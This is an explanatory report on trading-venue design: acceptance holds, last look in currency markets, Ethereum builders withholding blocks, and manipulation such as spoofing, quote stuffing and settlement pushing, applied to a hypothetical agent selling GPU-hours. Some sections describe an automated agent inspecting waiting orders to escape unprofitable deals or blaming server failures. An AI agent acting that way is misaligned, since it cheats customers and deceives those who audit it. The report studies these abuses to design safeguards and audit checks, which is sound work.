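The best evidence in favor is still Brown and Yang's finding that longer holds on Betfair came with narrower spreads and more betting. Evidence from share markets is less favorable. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding most acceptances for one to three milliseconds. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, concluded that fast makers on Alpha gained at the expense of the rest of the market, where trading became more expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Canada studied the same change and found no evidence that it affected market-wide trading costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

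A taker delay can hurt customers who trade on several exchanges at once. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and three exchanges each offer 1,000 at the same price. The fund sends an order to each exchange at the same time, and two trade immediately. The third exchange holds acceptances, so the maker there sees those trades and withdraws before the hold ends. The fund gets 2,000 shares and has to pay more for the rest, even though it wasn't sniping. Betting exchanges have less of this problem because their customers rarely split a bet.

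This may be why some venues limit the delay to quieter markets. Kraken now holds acceptances for a fixed time on some of its derivatives, but Kraken's *Maker Protection* excludes the ten most liquid perpetual futures of the main type to avoid slowing active takers there. Thin markets probably gain more from the delay, because they need makers more and have less to offer large customers to begin with.

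The effect on price discovery is harder to establish. Takers can't move the price until the hold ends, but makers can move it at once by changing their quotes. If makers read the same public data as snipers, little information reaches the price late. If a taker knows something that makers don't, the hold delays its effect on the price. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but one of several seconds might.

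### Polymarket's crypto markets in 2026

Polymarket changed its rules on fees, holds and settlement several times in 2026, in markets where the reference price is public and moves constantly. One such contract pays $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute or fifteen-minute window higher than it started, so its fair price follows the price of bitcoin on larger exchanges almost mechanically.

*OpenMarket* (2026) matched Polymarket's order books with Binance's prices and found that Polymarket's quotes responded to large price moves on Binance hundreds of milliseconds later. Some of this delay may be the time the data took to reach the researchers' recorder.

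The first change was a fee on takers in the fifteen-minute markets, which Polymarket introduced on January 7 and passed on to makers. Until then takers had paid nothing, and bots bought contracts whose price had not caught up with the exchanges. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the fee was highest near even odds, where the bots were most active, at about 3.15% of a 50-cent contract. Polymarket (2026) gives the peak as 1.56%. The two figures agree if Polymarket's is a share of the $1 payout, since 1.56 cents is about 3.1% of 50 cents.

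A fee works like a wider spread. Suppose bitcoin has a yearly volatility of 60% and is at its starting price with seven and a half minutes left. If it then rises by 2 basis points, the contract's fair value rises from 50 cents to about 53.5. A bot that buys from a stale offer at 50.5 cents makes 3 cents without a fee and about 1.4 cents with a fee of 1.56 cents. With the fee, the bot can't profit from moves of less than about 1.2 basis points. The fee therefore stops the frequent trades on small moves but not the trades after big jumps.

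The volume data are consistent with this, though they don't isolate sniping. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) shows that weekly volume in the fifteen-minute markets grew to $292 million by February, so the fee did not drive customers away. Automated accounts still made up 62% of taker volume in those markets between mid-February and mid-March, and 55% in the five-minute markets, which opened in February. Casual and regular traders accounted for only 4% to 5%, so any hold in these markets affects almost only programs.

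Polymarket had also been holding acceptances in these markets for 500 milliseconds. It removed the hold without an announcement, according to *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants*. The report already mentions the five-minute markets, and another hold was in force by early June, so the removal must have come between February and early June. The report quotes a trader who wrote that "latency is now the only moat". It contains no measurements, and it wrongly suggests that the hold had capped takers at 600 trades in five minutes. A hold delays each order but doesn't limit how many can wait at once.

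### Why a cancellable hold was a free option

By June the hold was 250 milliseconds, and takers could cancel during it. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents now and is equally likely to be worth 53 or 47 cents when the hold ends. A taker who buys at 50 and cannot cancel gains or loses 3 cents, for an average of zero. A taker who can cancel does so if the value has fallen and lets the order go through if it has risen. If the maker is too slow to withdraw the offer during the hold, this taker gains 1.5 cents per attempt on average, never loses, and can try four times a second.

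*Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) adds that bots sent and cancelled orders to find out how much makers were really offering. From June 5 Polymarket rejected cancellations during the hold and set aside the taker's money until the order was resolved. Otherwise a taker could have escaped the lock by spending the money elsewhere, because Polymarket checks the taker's balance again when the hold ends and rejects the order if the money is gone.

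With the lock, takers depend on competition among makers to protect them, as they do in the sports markets. Nobody seems to have published spreads or volumes from before and after the change.

### Averaged settlement and shorter holds

The next changes, in August, concerned settlement. The markets had settled on a single price at the end of the window, which a trader could briefly move by trading bitcoin itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that after the five-minute contract opened, trading in the ordinary bitcoin market spiked at settlement times and caused large price reversals. In its model, manipulators and the prediction market's maker gain at the expense of ordinary customers.

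Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) records that these markets switched to average prices on August 7, and that the averaging window for the five-minute markets grew from 30 to 60 seconds a week later. Pushing the price up 6 basis points for the final second now raises the settlement price only 0.1 basis points. The average also helps makers late in the window, because a jump in the last second seldom changes the outcome.

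On August 17 Polymarket cut the hold from 250 milliseconds to 50, then raised it to 150 on September 4. It gave no reasons. It may have thought makers needed less time after it introduced a faster matching system in late July. The partial reversal after 18 days suggests that 50 milliseconds was too short, as do the slow quote responses in *OpenMarket*.

Even a 150-millisecond wait may not be long enough. EconoTimes' *Polymarket's Nex Logs 3.76-Millisecond P99 Order Latency in Tests* (2026) reports that the slowest 1% of cancellations in the current system take about 628 milliseconds or more, so even a maker that reacts instantly can be too late. The same figure for Polymarket's planned replacement, which could start in mid-December, is 3.2 milliseconds. With that system, 150 milliseconds would be ample for a maker with a fast price feed.

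The changes in the hold would make a good experiment, since anyone can record the order books. The September increase is a cleaner test than the August cut, which came only three days after the longer averaging window was introduced. A researcher should measure the amount on offer as well as the spread, because *OpenMarket* found that the fifteen-minute bitcoin books were usually already one tick wide, the narrowest possible spread.

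Makers also have to find out how long the hold currently lasts. Polymarket's page on the life of an order still lists 250 milliseconds, although the newer changelog lists 150. A maker that trusts the older page will overestimate the hold by 100 milliseconds. A program can ask the exchange whether a market has a hold, but the exchange returns only a yes-or-no flag, not the length. A maker can measure the length by timing a small acceptance of its own, because the API replies only when the hold is over.

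### A hold on the agent's own API

The GPU agent runs its own venue, so it can add a hold without asking anybody. The hold has to be longer than the time between a jump and the withdrawal taking effect. With a reading every 30 seconds and 5 seconds to act, it must last more than 35 seconds. Someone renting a processor for an hour may not mind the wait, but some customers will go elsewhere. With one jump every two hours and a limit of 5 hours sold between readings, the bot costs the agent 75 cents an hour. Ordinary customers bring in $6 an hour, so the hold is worth adding only if it drives away fewer than one in eight of them.

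A shorter hold works if the agent also reads the wholesale price more often. If a simple program reads it every second and needs half a second to withdraw the offer, a hold of 2 seconds is enough. Frequent readings help the agent little without a hold, but with this one it only has to read the new price and withdraw the offer within 2 seconds.

The rules should follow the better venues:

- The agent should announce the hold and include its length with each price. Kraken publishes it in milliseconds for each market, so a customer's program can read it before ordering.
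- The hold should be the same for every buyer. An exemption for favored customers, like Crypto.com's for market makers, would give the bot a reason to buy through one of them. A length chosen order by order would let the agent stall only the orders it disliked.
- Customers should not be able to cancel during the hold, and the agent should reserve their payment at the start.
- If the agent lowers its price during the hold, the waiting customer should pay the lower price. Otherwise the agent would profit from every fall in the wholesale price while avoiding every rise.

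The company also has to change its terms, which promised to honor every order that reached the API before a withdrawal. The new terms could read: "We fill orders two seconds after they arrive, at the price you accepted or a lower one. If we withdraw or raise the price before then, your order lapses and you pay nothing."

The GPU agent can see waiting orders in its own API, which a maker on an exchange usually can't. The program that decides on withdrawals should therefore receive only the wholesale price. Otherwise the hold becomes a last look, in which the agent can inspect an order before deciding whether to fill it.

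## Preventing the agent from escaping deals already made

An agent that can see a waiting order before deciding whether to withdraw its offer can back out of exactly the deals that have become unfavorable. Honest withdrawal depends on the agent not knowing whether anyone has accepted. It breaks no promise by taking down an offer because the wholesale price has jumped, provided it would have done so with no orders waiting. But if it sees an order and refuses it because the sale is no longer profitable, it was never really offering to sell at that price.

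Suppose a customer orders one GPU-hour at $2.10 while the wholesale price is $2.00. By the end of the hold, the wholesale price is equally likely to be $1.80 or $2.20. The agent then reprices to 10 cents above wholesale, and if the order failed, the customer buys at the new price.

| Rule | Customer pays if wholesale falls to $1.80 | Customer pays if wholesale rises to $2.20 | Customer's average price | Agent's average profit |
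|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill every order at $2.10 | $2.10 | $2.10 | $2.10 | 10 cents |
| Refuse orders that would lose money | $2.10 | $2.30, after a refusal | $2.20 | 20 cents |
| Withdraw after a rise, pass on a fall | $1.90 | $2.30, after the order lapses | $2.10 | 10 cents |

The right to refuse gives the agent a free option at the customer's expense. The hold on the agent's own API, described in the previous section, avoids this because it follows the rule in the last row.

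An agent that may refuse orders can also advertise prices it would honor only if its costs fell. Suppose it offers hours at $1.95, which is 5 cents less than it pays for them on average. If it had to fill every order, it would lose money. If it can refuse, it sells only after the wholesale price has dropped to $1.80, and makes 15 cents an hour half the time. A rival that stands by its prices cannot match $1.95 without losing money, and customers get that price only after the wholesale price has fallen, when it is no longer a bargain.

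### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers have long had a right, called last look, to reject a trade after a customer accepts their quote. Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton (2018), in *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look*, explain why dealers want it. Currencies have no central exchange, and the main ones can trade on more than 20 electronic venues, so a large dealer may offer the same money on many of them at once. If a customer accepts all those quotes together, the dealer ends up with a far bigger position than it wanted as the price moves against it. Some venues therefore give the dealer a window, usually measured in milliseconds, in which it can reject a trade if the price has moved unfavorably by more than a set threshold.

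Dealers argue that this protection lets them quote tighter prices, and the model of Cartea and colleagues supports this. Dealers in the model break even. They cannot tell fast traders, who trade only on stale quotes, from slow ones, who sometimes trade on a stale quote without knowing it. In one example, where 15% of traders are fast, last look cuts the spread from 12% to 6.5% of a typical price move between quotes when its threshold is set to suit slow traders best.

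Slow traders save much less than this suggests. With last look, the dealer rejects their best trades, the ones where the price moved in their favor. By the formulas in the paper, the dealer rejects about 16% of fast traders' orders and 2% of slow traders' orders. A slow trader's cost on accepted trades is then about 9% of a typical move. Rejected traders also have to trade again at a worse price. Cartea and colleagues count half the threshold as the cost of each rejection, which brings the total to about 11.3%, only slightly below the original 12%. If each rejection cost the whole threshold, the total would be nearly 14%, and slow traders would be better off without last look. That higher estimate is reasonable, since the price has moved by more than the threshold in every trade the dealer rejects.

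Last look works best when prices trend, because a move that a sniper has exploited will probably continue during the window and push the trade past the threshold. When prices tend to reverse, the dealer has more trouble identifying snipers and has to quote wider spreads.

### Symmetric and one-sided rejection

A one-sided rule rejects trades when the price moves against the dealer and keeps them when it moves the other way. A symmetric rule treats both directions alike, for example by rejecting every trade after a large move in either direction. Oomen (2017) compares several such designs and also considers giving customers part of the gain.

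Barzykin (2026), in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, tests one of these designs. The dealer rejects the trade if the price has moved against it by more than a threshold. If the price has moved in the dealer's favor by more than the threshold, the dealer fills the trade and gives the customer the excess. Barzykin, who works at HSBC, computed the dealer's best policy under each rule, assuming quotes are a second old when the customer's request arrives.

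| Rule | Spread | Orders rejected | Dealer's profit after a charge for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejections | 0.89 basis points | 0% | 195.1 |
| Dealer rejects as it likes | 0.53 basis points | 33% | 201.7 |
| Symmetric threshold with rebate | 0.71 basis points | 17% | 199.4 |

The symmetric rule halves the rejections and still leaves the dealer about two-thirds of what it gains from free rejection. The dealer that turns away a third of its customers quotes the tightest spread, so a customer who compares only quoted prices will choose the one that rejects the most.

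If customers send fewer orders to dealers that often reject them, dealers reject far fewer orders under both rules. At the strongest customer response Barzykin tried, the dealer rejected 6% of orders when unrestricted and 5% under the symmetric rule. But reputation did not remove the incentive to reject orders. In another calculation, a dealer whose record was already bad quoted tighter prices to win customers back and rejected more of their orders.

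The one-second delay is deliberately long. With delays of 100 milliseconds or less, Barzykin's dealer had no reason to reject anything. Institutional dealers have also moved towards deciding as soon as a request arrives, rather than watching the price first, which leaves only the delay before the request reaches them.

### The Barclays penalty and the FX Global Code

One-sided rejection cost Barclays $150 million in November 2015. According to the law firm Steptoe, the bank's "last look" system held each incoming order for a set time and rejected it if the market price had moved too far. The financial news site London South East reports that New York's Department of Financial Services found Barclays had used last look as a "general filter" against orders it predicted would be unprofitable. According to DW's *Additional forex scandal fine for Barclays* (2015), the bank also agreed to dismiss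 a senior executive.

Barclays made its rule symmetric in the autumn of 2014, after the investigation began, but it missed one trading platform, so about 7% of its trading volume stayed under the one-sided rule until August 2015. Anyone who fixes such a rule should therefore check the results on every route that orders take.

Dealers now have a written standard in the GFXC's *FX Global Code*, a voluntary set of principles drawn up by central banks and market participants from 20 jurisdictions. Principle 17 allows dealers to use last look to check that an order is valid and its price still right. They should disclose how long they take and whether price changes in either direction affect their decision. A dealer can follow the Code even if it considers price changes in only one direction, as long as it discloses this.

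Since a December 2017 revision of the Code, dealers also should not trade on the information in a customer's request during the last look window (Golovtchenko, 2017, *GFXC Revises Last Look Section of the FX Global Code of Conduct*). Otherwise a dealer could see an order for euros, buy euros itself, and then refuse the customer because the price had gone up. The Code makes an exception for "cover and deal", where both sides agree beforehand that the dealer will buy first and pass everything on. The committee behind the Code added a guidance paper on last look in 2021 (GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code*) and published fuller disclosure forms for dealers with the current version, dated December 2024 (GFXC, 2025).

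### Ethereum builders who commit and then withhold

A planned change to the Ethereum blockchain would create a similar right by accident. Every 12 seconds, one participant, the proposer, adds a block of transactions. Most proposers get the block from a specialist firm called a builder, through a trusted intermediary that publishes the block once the proposer has signed for it. The change, known as ePBS, would remove the need for the intermediary. The proposer would commit to a block without seeing it, and the builder would publish the contents a few seconds later. If the builder failed to publish in time, none of the block's transactions would take place.

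*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) shows how a builder could profit by deliberately failing to deliver its full block. The builder includes a purchase of ether from an automated pool in its block, then watches the price on a large exchange. It publishes the block if the price rises, but if the price falls far enough, it withholds part of the block's data and the purchase never happens. It owes the proposer its bid either way, so the bid doesn't affect the choice. Under the schedule the paper examines, the builder would have about eight seconds to decide.

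In one real block, the builder Titan had a profit of 0.058 ether when the slot began. The price of ether then fell, and eight seconds later Titan had a loss of 0.064 ether on the block. Titan had to bear that loss, but under the new design it could have backed out.

Mazorra and colleagues ran the same calculation on nearly 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025 and found that withholding would have been profitable in 0.82% of them. The share rose to about 6% on the most volatile day, when users most need their transactions to go through. It was also much higher for builders that earn mainly from trading against stale pool prices. Titan's share was 0.66%, while one tiny builder that got about 85% of its blocks' value from such trading had a share of 23%.

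These figures probably understate the problem, because the builders did not have this option at the time and did not plan for it. A builder with the option would buy more, since it could cancel purchases that turned out badly. In the simplest version of the model, where the block contains nothing else of value, the builder would withhold about 73% of the time. However, some price falls came from the traders' own sales on the exchange, which makes the option look more valuable than it was.

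The people who deposit money in the pools are hurt most directly, because they bear the loss when the price moves in the builder's favor, and the trade doesn't go through when it would have favored them. Everyone else with a transaction in the empty block has to wait for a later block.

One remedy in the study, shortening the window from eight seconds to two, would cut profitable withholding by more than 77% but give up much of the extra capacity the change is meant to provide. The other, a fixed penalty of 0.075 ether, would cut withholding by about 75%. No single fixed penalty suits every day, so a follow-up proposal, *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS*, would add 0.02 ether to the penalty after each failed delivery and subtract 0.0001 after each success. It takes 200 successes to cancel one failure, so the penalty rises as long as more than about one slot in 200 fails. In a test on past data,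 the failure rate was 0.3% and the penalty averaged about 0.03 ether.

A fixed penalty deters an agent least when backing out of a deal is most profitable. On August 5, 2024, seven blocks accounted for more than half of the day's value from the option to withhold blocks. A fixed penalty of 0.5 ether would have cut the share of blocks worth withholding from 3.8% to 0.3%, but it would have cut the option's total value only from 48 ether to 22.

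Developers discussed the rising penalty in December 2025 (*EIP-7732 Breakout Room Call #28, December 5, 2025*). One of them objected to a variant that would fine proposers, because a software bug could then cost honest ones money. The main changes listed in the specification, *EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024), do not include a penalty for withholding. The specification had reached its last-call stage by the autumn of 2026. The deadline for the last part of the data is now nine seconds into the slot instead of ten, which shortens the window to roughly seven seconds. According to *ePBS, distilled* (mike, 2026), the teams that write Ethereum's software hope to shut out builders who withhold. The same article predicts that most builders will pay proposers with an ordinary transfer on the chain instead of from their deposit. If that transfer is inside the withheld block, the proposer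 is not paid unless the builder keeps its word. The upgrade is due on a test network on December 15, and developers have not set a date for the main network (*Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, EconoTimes, 2026).

### Making an escape cost something

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts for negotiations between software agents. Under these contracts, either side may leave the deal by paying a fee fixed in advance. In the table at the start of this section, a refused customer pays $2.30 instead of $2.10. If the agent had to pay that customer a 20-cent fee for refusing, it would end up 10 cents behind whether or not it refused.

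Leaving would still make sense after a genuine breakdown. Suppose the wholesaler runs out of machines, the only other source charges the agent $4.00 an hour, and a competitor sells to customers at $2.50. Filling the order would cost the agent $1.90. Paying the customer 40 cents to buy from the competitor leaves the customer no worse off and saves the agent $1.50. Sandholm and Lesser noted that a party that wants to leave such a contract may wait, hoping the other side will leave first and pay the fee. They found that these contracts could still make both sides better off than fully binding ones.

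A fixed fee has the same weakness as a fixed penalty on Ethereum. If the wholesale price jumps to $2.40, the agent loses 30 cents by filling the order. If it refuses, it pays the 20-cent fee but earns its usual 10 cents on the replacement sale, so it loses only 10 cents. The fee should therefore be the difference between the accepted price and the price the customer has to pay instead.

The agent also has to be able to pay. With a limit of 5 hours between readings and a replacement price of $2.50, it would owe at most $2 per interval, so a deposit of a few dollars would be enough. Large deposits are harder to justify because they keep small firms out, a concern Mazorra and colleagues raise about penalties on builders.

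Rejection rates are easy to publish, but a single figure can mislead. An agent that refuses only 1% of orders could still be refusing every order placed just before a price rise. The agent should publish the rate separately for orders after which the price rose, fell or stayed the same, next to its quoted prices. An audit log gives stronger evidence by recording when each order arrived, when the agent decided, and which data the deciding program received. The operator should send a copy of each entry to an outside party as it is recorded, so that the operator can't rewrite the log after a complaint.

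Australia's electricity market has rules on changing offers before they are accepted. Generators offer their output at a range of prices and may shift quantities between those prices until shortly before the market operator decides who runs. A generator can therefore offer cheap power all day and move it to a very high price at the last minute, when rivals have no time to start their plants. The old rule required "good faith", and the regulator lost a court case under it in 2011 against Stanwell, a Queensland generator.

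A newer rule, in force since July 2016, bans false or misleading bids and requires a generator to change its bid as soon as practicable after a real change in conditions. For late rebids, the generator must also record at the time what changed, when it changed, when the generator learned of it, and why it rebid. The rule covers agents that post prices they plan to withdraw, which refusal fees miss because these agents never refuse an order. In a busy market, however, a generator can always point to some recent change to justify a rebid. An automated agent can meet a stricter standard by naming its triggers and thresholds in advance and logging which one fired.

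### Telling a fair rule from an abused one

Someone with the log can check the agent's conduct without asking what anybody intended:

1. **Replay the withdrawals without the orders.** Run the withdrawal program on the recorded wholesale prices with no customers. If the agent made withdrawals that the replay doesn't reproduce, they depended on something other than the price, most likely the waiting orders.
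2. **Compare rises with falls.** Suppose the wholesale price moved by at least 10 cents during 24 holds, 12 times in each direction. Under the fair rule, 12 orders lapse and 12 customers pay less. If 12 orders lapsed and nobody paid less, the agent has been running a one-sided last look.
3. **Look at the timing.** Every order should wait equally long. If the orders that failed waited longer than those that went through, the agent was probably watching the price before it decided.
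4. **Compare customers.** After the same price move, a large order should be as likely to go through as a small one, and a stranger's as likely as a regular's.
5. **Check what the agent bought.** If it bought hours wholesale between receiving an order and refusing it, it was trading on the customer's information.

An agent that may not refuse a deal can still claim that its server went down, so technical failures need a separate check. Genuine failures may well be more common on volatile days, when systems are busy, but they should follow price rises and falls about equally often. If 18 of 20 failures spared the agent a loss, chance alone would produce a record at least that lopsided only about once in 5,000 times.

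## Preventing adversaries from forcing a withdrawal

An agent can follow its withdrawal rule honestly, log every decision, and still leave the market needlessly because somebody else set off the trigger. Competitors may want to set it off, because when the agent that sells GPU-hours takes its offer down, some of its customers will buy from the next cheapest seller.

Suppose that seller charges $2.30 and pays the same wholesale price of $2.00, so it earns 30 cents on each hour. The agent normally gets one customer a minute. If they all go to the rival, a ten-minute suspension is worth about $3 to the rival and a one-minute suspension is worth 30 cents. The agent's rule is safe from this rival only if

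cost of faking the trigger > (customers per minute) × (rival's margin) × (minutes of absence).

Only the rival's extra spending counts as a cost. If it buys 5 hours from the agent at $2.10, it can resell them, so it loses only the 10 cents an hour it would have saved by buying wholesale. The table applies the condition to four triggers. The last row assumes that pushing the wholesale price above $2.10 would require the rival to rent 500 hours it cannot use.

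| Trigger | How the rival fakes it | Extra cost | Pays for a ten-minute absence? | Pays for a one-minute absence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for 5 hours within ten seconds | Sends the orders and lets the payments fail | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Five falls in a row in the wholesaler's free machines | Splits a purchase it was going to make anyway into five steps | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| 5 paid hours sold within ten seconds | Buys the hours and resells them | $0.50 | Yes | No |
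| Wholesale price above $2.10 | Rents 500 hours it cannot use | $1,000 | No | No |

The absence is worth much more to the rival if customers don't come back. In an earlier example, one in ten customers who found no offer never returned, and each of those would have bought another 100 hours. If they all switch to the rival, each is worth another $30 to it, and a one-minute absence is worth $3.30 instead of 30 cents. The rival then profits from faking 5 paid sales for 50 cents even if the suspension lasts only a minute.

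Reaching the limit on sales between readings also withdraws the offer briefly, and a rival can force this by buying up the limit. If the agent sells at most 1 hour every 30 seconds, the rival pays 10 cents extra to keep out half a customer on average, which is worth 15 cents to the rival. With a limit of 2, the attack costs 20 cents and is no longer profitable, as long as the customers come back.

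### Clearing other makers' offers on Polymarket

On Polymarket, attackers could remove other makers' offers for about two cents each time. The exchange's servers match orders and immediately report each trade to both sides. Shortly afterwards, Polymarket sends the trade to the Polygon blockchain, which moves the money and the contracts. Customers controlled the wallets that held their money, so they could spoil a trade after it was matched but before it settled. A customer could empty the wallet, cancel the exchange's permission to take money from it, raise a counter that invalidated every order signed earlier, or program the wallet to refuse delivery. The settlement then failed, along with any other orders in the same batch.

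Chen, Long and Su (2026), in *Ghost-Filled Orders*, replayed 1,824,926 settlements that failed between August 2025 and May 2026. For each one, they found the check that had failed and worked out who could have made it fail. Only 2.8% failed on a check that was Polymarket's responsibility. For the rest, they searched the responsible account for the transaction that had caused the failure and found it in 96.6% of cases. These transactions' fees averaged 1.7 cents.

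Some of these customers had emptied their wallets hours earlier and left an old order standing, without meaning to spoil a trade. The timing is a better clue to intent. When a wallet held too little money, 46% of the transactions that had drained it were in the same block as the failed settlement, and 72% were in the same block or the one before. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 2.04 million failures up to August 2026, which did not count, for example, a wallet that ran short because of another trade. They attributed 48.8% of the failures to deliberate cancellation.

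Chen and colleagues also checked how the failed orders would have turned out. In 757,580 cases, the customer spoiled the trade in the last minute before the market ended or later, and 94% of those orders would have lost money. Their owners avoided $61.3 million in losses and gave up $0.4 million in gains. Accidental failures would have affected winning and losing orders alike, so this imbalance is strong evidence of intent. These figures don't measure profit, because the traders would never have sent most of these orders if they couldn't escape them.

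The same trick works against makers. When an attacker accepts a maker's offer, the offer leaves the order book. If settlement then fails, the maker has neither a trade nor an offer in the book. Other customers have to trade with the remaining offers, some of which the attacker may have placed at worse prices.

Something similar happened in a five-minute bitcoin market on May 4, 2026. Failed settlements came in seven bursts, and in six of them a single address caused more than 91% of the failures. The price jumped during each burst. One account with standing bids repeatedly bought at the lowest prices and sold near the end of the window.

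Chen and colleagues found 64,604 such bursts, which they defined as runs of blocks with at least five failures each in the same market. In 77% of them, one address accounted for at least 90% of the failures. They could compare prices in the 10,017 bursts that had trades before, during and after. In 63.88% of these, the price during the burst was higher or lower than both the price before and the price after, which they regard as a genuine spike or dip.

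That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the three prices were only random noise around a steady value, the middle one would be the highest or the lowest two-thirds of the time. Comparing these periods with similar ones without failed settlements would show how many of the spikes are due to chance. The concentration of failures in single addresses is more convincing, because chance would not produce it.

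The data also cannot prove who benefited. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers* reports that traders had complained of attackers using the gap to drive out competing makers. Chen and colleagues found no clear link between the accounts that spoiled trades and the makers who profited, but an attacker would naturally use separate accounts, so this does not show that those makers were uninvolved.

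Shen and colleagues describe a case where the two sides do seem to be connected. In a market on women's speed skating, ten wallets under common control posted offers that looked like a riskless profit. A trading bot took some of them, and the wallets then cancelled. This left the bot with contracts it had to sell at a loss to a bid that another wallet had placed in advance. That wallet later collected $4,415.

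Polymarket removed the counter on April 28. Attackers turned to wallets that refuse delivery, and in one hour on May 4 about 24% of all settlements failed. That day Polymarket began moving customers to new wallets, from which they cannot withdraw money or permissions without Polymarket's cooperation. Daily failures fell from about 8% of settlements to 0.3% within two days and have averaged 0.04% since. The drawback is that customers no longer have sole control of their money.

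The GPU agent has the same weakness if it counts orders before collecting payment. If it collects payment first, faking a burst of orders costs at least 50 cents instead of nothing. Early payment matters more if the agent holds orders. One of three other prediction markets that Chen and colleagues tested waits up to ten seconds before settling a trade. Customers could not cancel through the market's API during the wait, but they could still empty their wallets, so the wait gave attackers more time to decide whether they wanted the trade.

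### Flooding a data feed

The agent stops renewing its offers when its latest wholesale reading is more than 35 seconds old, so a rival can force it to withdraw by delaying the readings. Stock traders call a version of this tactic "quote stuffing". *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (2019) describes it as flooding other traders' data feeds so that they cannot follow the market.

*Quote Stuffing*, a study of American exchanges, found that over 74% of listed securities had at least one burst of extreme quoting during 2010. Trading was more expensive and prices were more volatile during the bursts. However, the study did not measure motives. A faulty program or real news could also cause a burst, and news would make trading more expensive by itself.

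If a rival slows the price feed, the agent should not relax its limit on the age of readings, because the rival may be planning to snipe its outdated offers. The agent can make readings harder to delay by using a private connection to the wholesaler, adding a second source, and keeping price readings and withdrawals on a separate line from customer orders. These measures cost money but do not slow the agent's reactions. A flood of requests can also block the agent's own API, which shuts customers out regardless of what triggers a withdrawal. Rate limits help if the attacker cannot easily open new accounts.

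### False orders

Many quoting programs use the order book to predict price changes. A trader can mislead them by placing orders that it plans to cancel, which is called spoofing. For example, a trader that wants to buy a share cheaply might place a small genuine bid just below the market and then a much larger offer to sell. Programs that treat the large offer as a sign of selling pressure lower their prices, one of them sells to the genuine bid, and the trader cancels the large offer.

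Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, looked for this pattern in 127 Canadian shares in 2010 and 2011, using records that identified each trader by a code. Among other criteria, a suspicious order had to be larger than a genuine order the same trader had placed on the other side less than a second before, and the trader had to cancel it within a second after the genuine order traded or was withdrawn. The average share had 128 attempts a day, of which 5 succeeded, which is enough to make the strategy profitable when a failed attempt costs almost nothing.

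Some of these orders may have come from honest makers changing their minds. But the filters were strict, and Brogaard and colleagues found that ordinary market making had the opposite association with market quality. Their best evidence that spoofing is deliberate is that it fell when legal risk rose. In the five days after the SEC announced a manipulation case, spoofing fell in Canadian shares that also trade in the United States, relative to those that don't.

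The false orders usually sit some distance from the best price, because a large offer at the best price influences other programs but somebody might accept it. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how the price responds to the size and position of a new order. By their estimate, 31% of large orders placed over four days could have misled the market profitably. Most of those orders may have been honest, so the estimate shows how easy the signal is to fake but not how often traders faked it.

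An agent that doesn't use the order book is much harder to fool. In the simulations of *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), ten programs predicted prices from the order book, while a thousand others traded on their own estimates of value. Spoofing hurt the ten and indirectly helped the others, probably because the ten had been exploiting the others. An agent that needs the order book should give most weight to orders that somebody could accept at once, since anyone who places a false one risks having it accepted.

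The wholesaler's count of available machines is a similar signal. If customers can reserve machines and cancel free of charge, a rival can create an apparent shortage without renting any.

### Pushing the reference price

A rival can also move the price that the agent tracks, as some holders of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract did by trading bitcoin just before settlement. The November 2026 version of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* has the fullest measurements. After the contract opened in February, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%, and part of the price change disappeared within the next ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news would have lasted.

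The study classifies the 10% of windows with the largest late trading as manipulated. In manipulated windows where one side had a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close, that side lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. The study identifies 821 wallets as manipulators, which together gained $8.2 million in about two months, mostly from small traders.

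The wallets' gains are less reliable than the price data because the study identifies manipulators by their profits, and some may have been lucky. The same method found 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before Polymarket switched to average settlement prices in August, and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Luck explains part of that drop, but it does not explain why the late spikes in bitcoin trading also largely disappeared.

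A rival's gain from faking may come from another market. The typical window had only about $105,000 of contracts, compared with $3.15 million of bitcoin trading on Binance, yet traders still found it worthwhile to push the larger market. Similarly, someone with a bet on an agent's price may gain more from its absence than a competing seller would. The cost of faking also varies with the time. Manipulated windows were more common overnight and at weekends, when a given sum moves the price further, so the condition has to hold at the cheapest time to attack.

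CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* describes an attack on bots that quoted prices for a contract on the cryptocurrency XRP. The trader bought so many contracts that their price rose to 70 cents even though XRP was falling. The bots sold more as the price rose, and the trader collected 77,000 contracts at an average of 48 cents. Two minutes before settlement, a wallet reportedly linked to the trader bought $1 million of XRP, which raised XRP's price by about 0.5% and made the contracts pay $1 each. In total, they paid about $40,000 more than they had cost. The bots would have done better to withdraw their offers when the contract price and the XRP price moved in opposite directions.

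Averaging would also help the GPU agent, but it would make the agent slower to react. Suppose the agent reads the wholesale price every second and withdraws when the average of the past minute passes $2.10. If a rival pushes the price from $2.00 to $2.40 for ten seconds, the average reaches only $2.07 and the agent stays. If the price jumps to $2.40 and remains there, the agent reacts 15 seconds late, which gives the bot plenty of time to buy at the old price. The agent then relies on its sales limit to contain the loss.

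### A robot that two traders learned to steer

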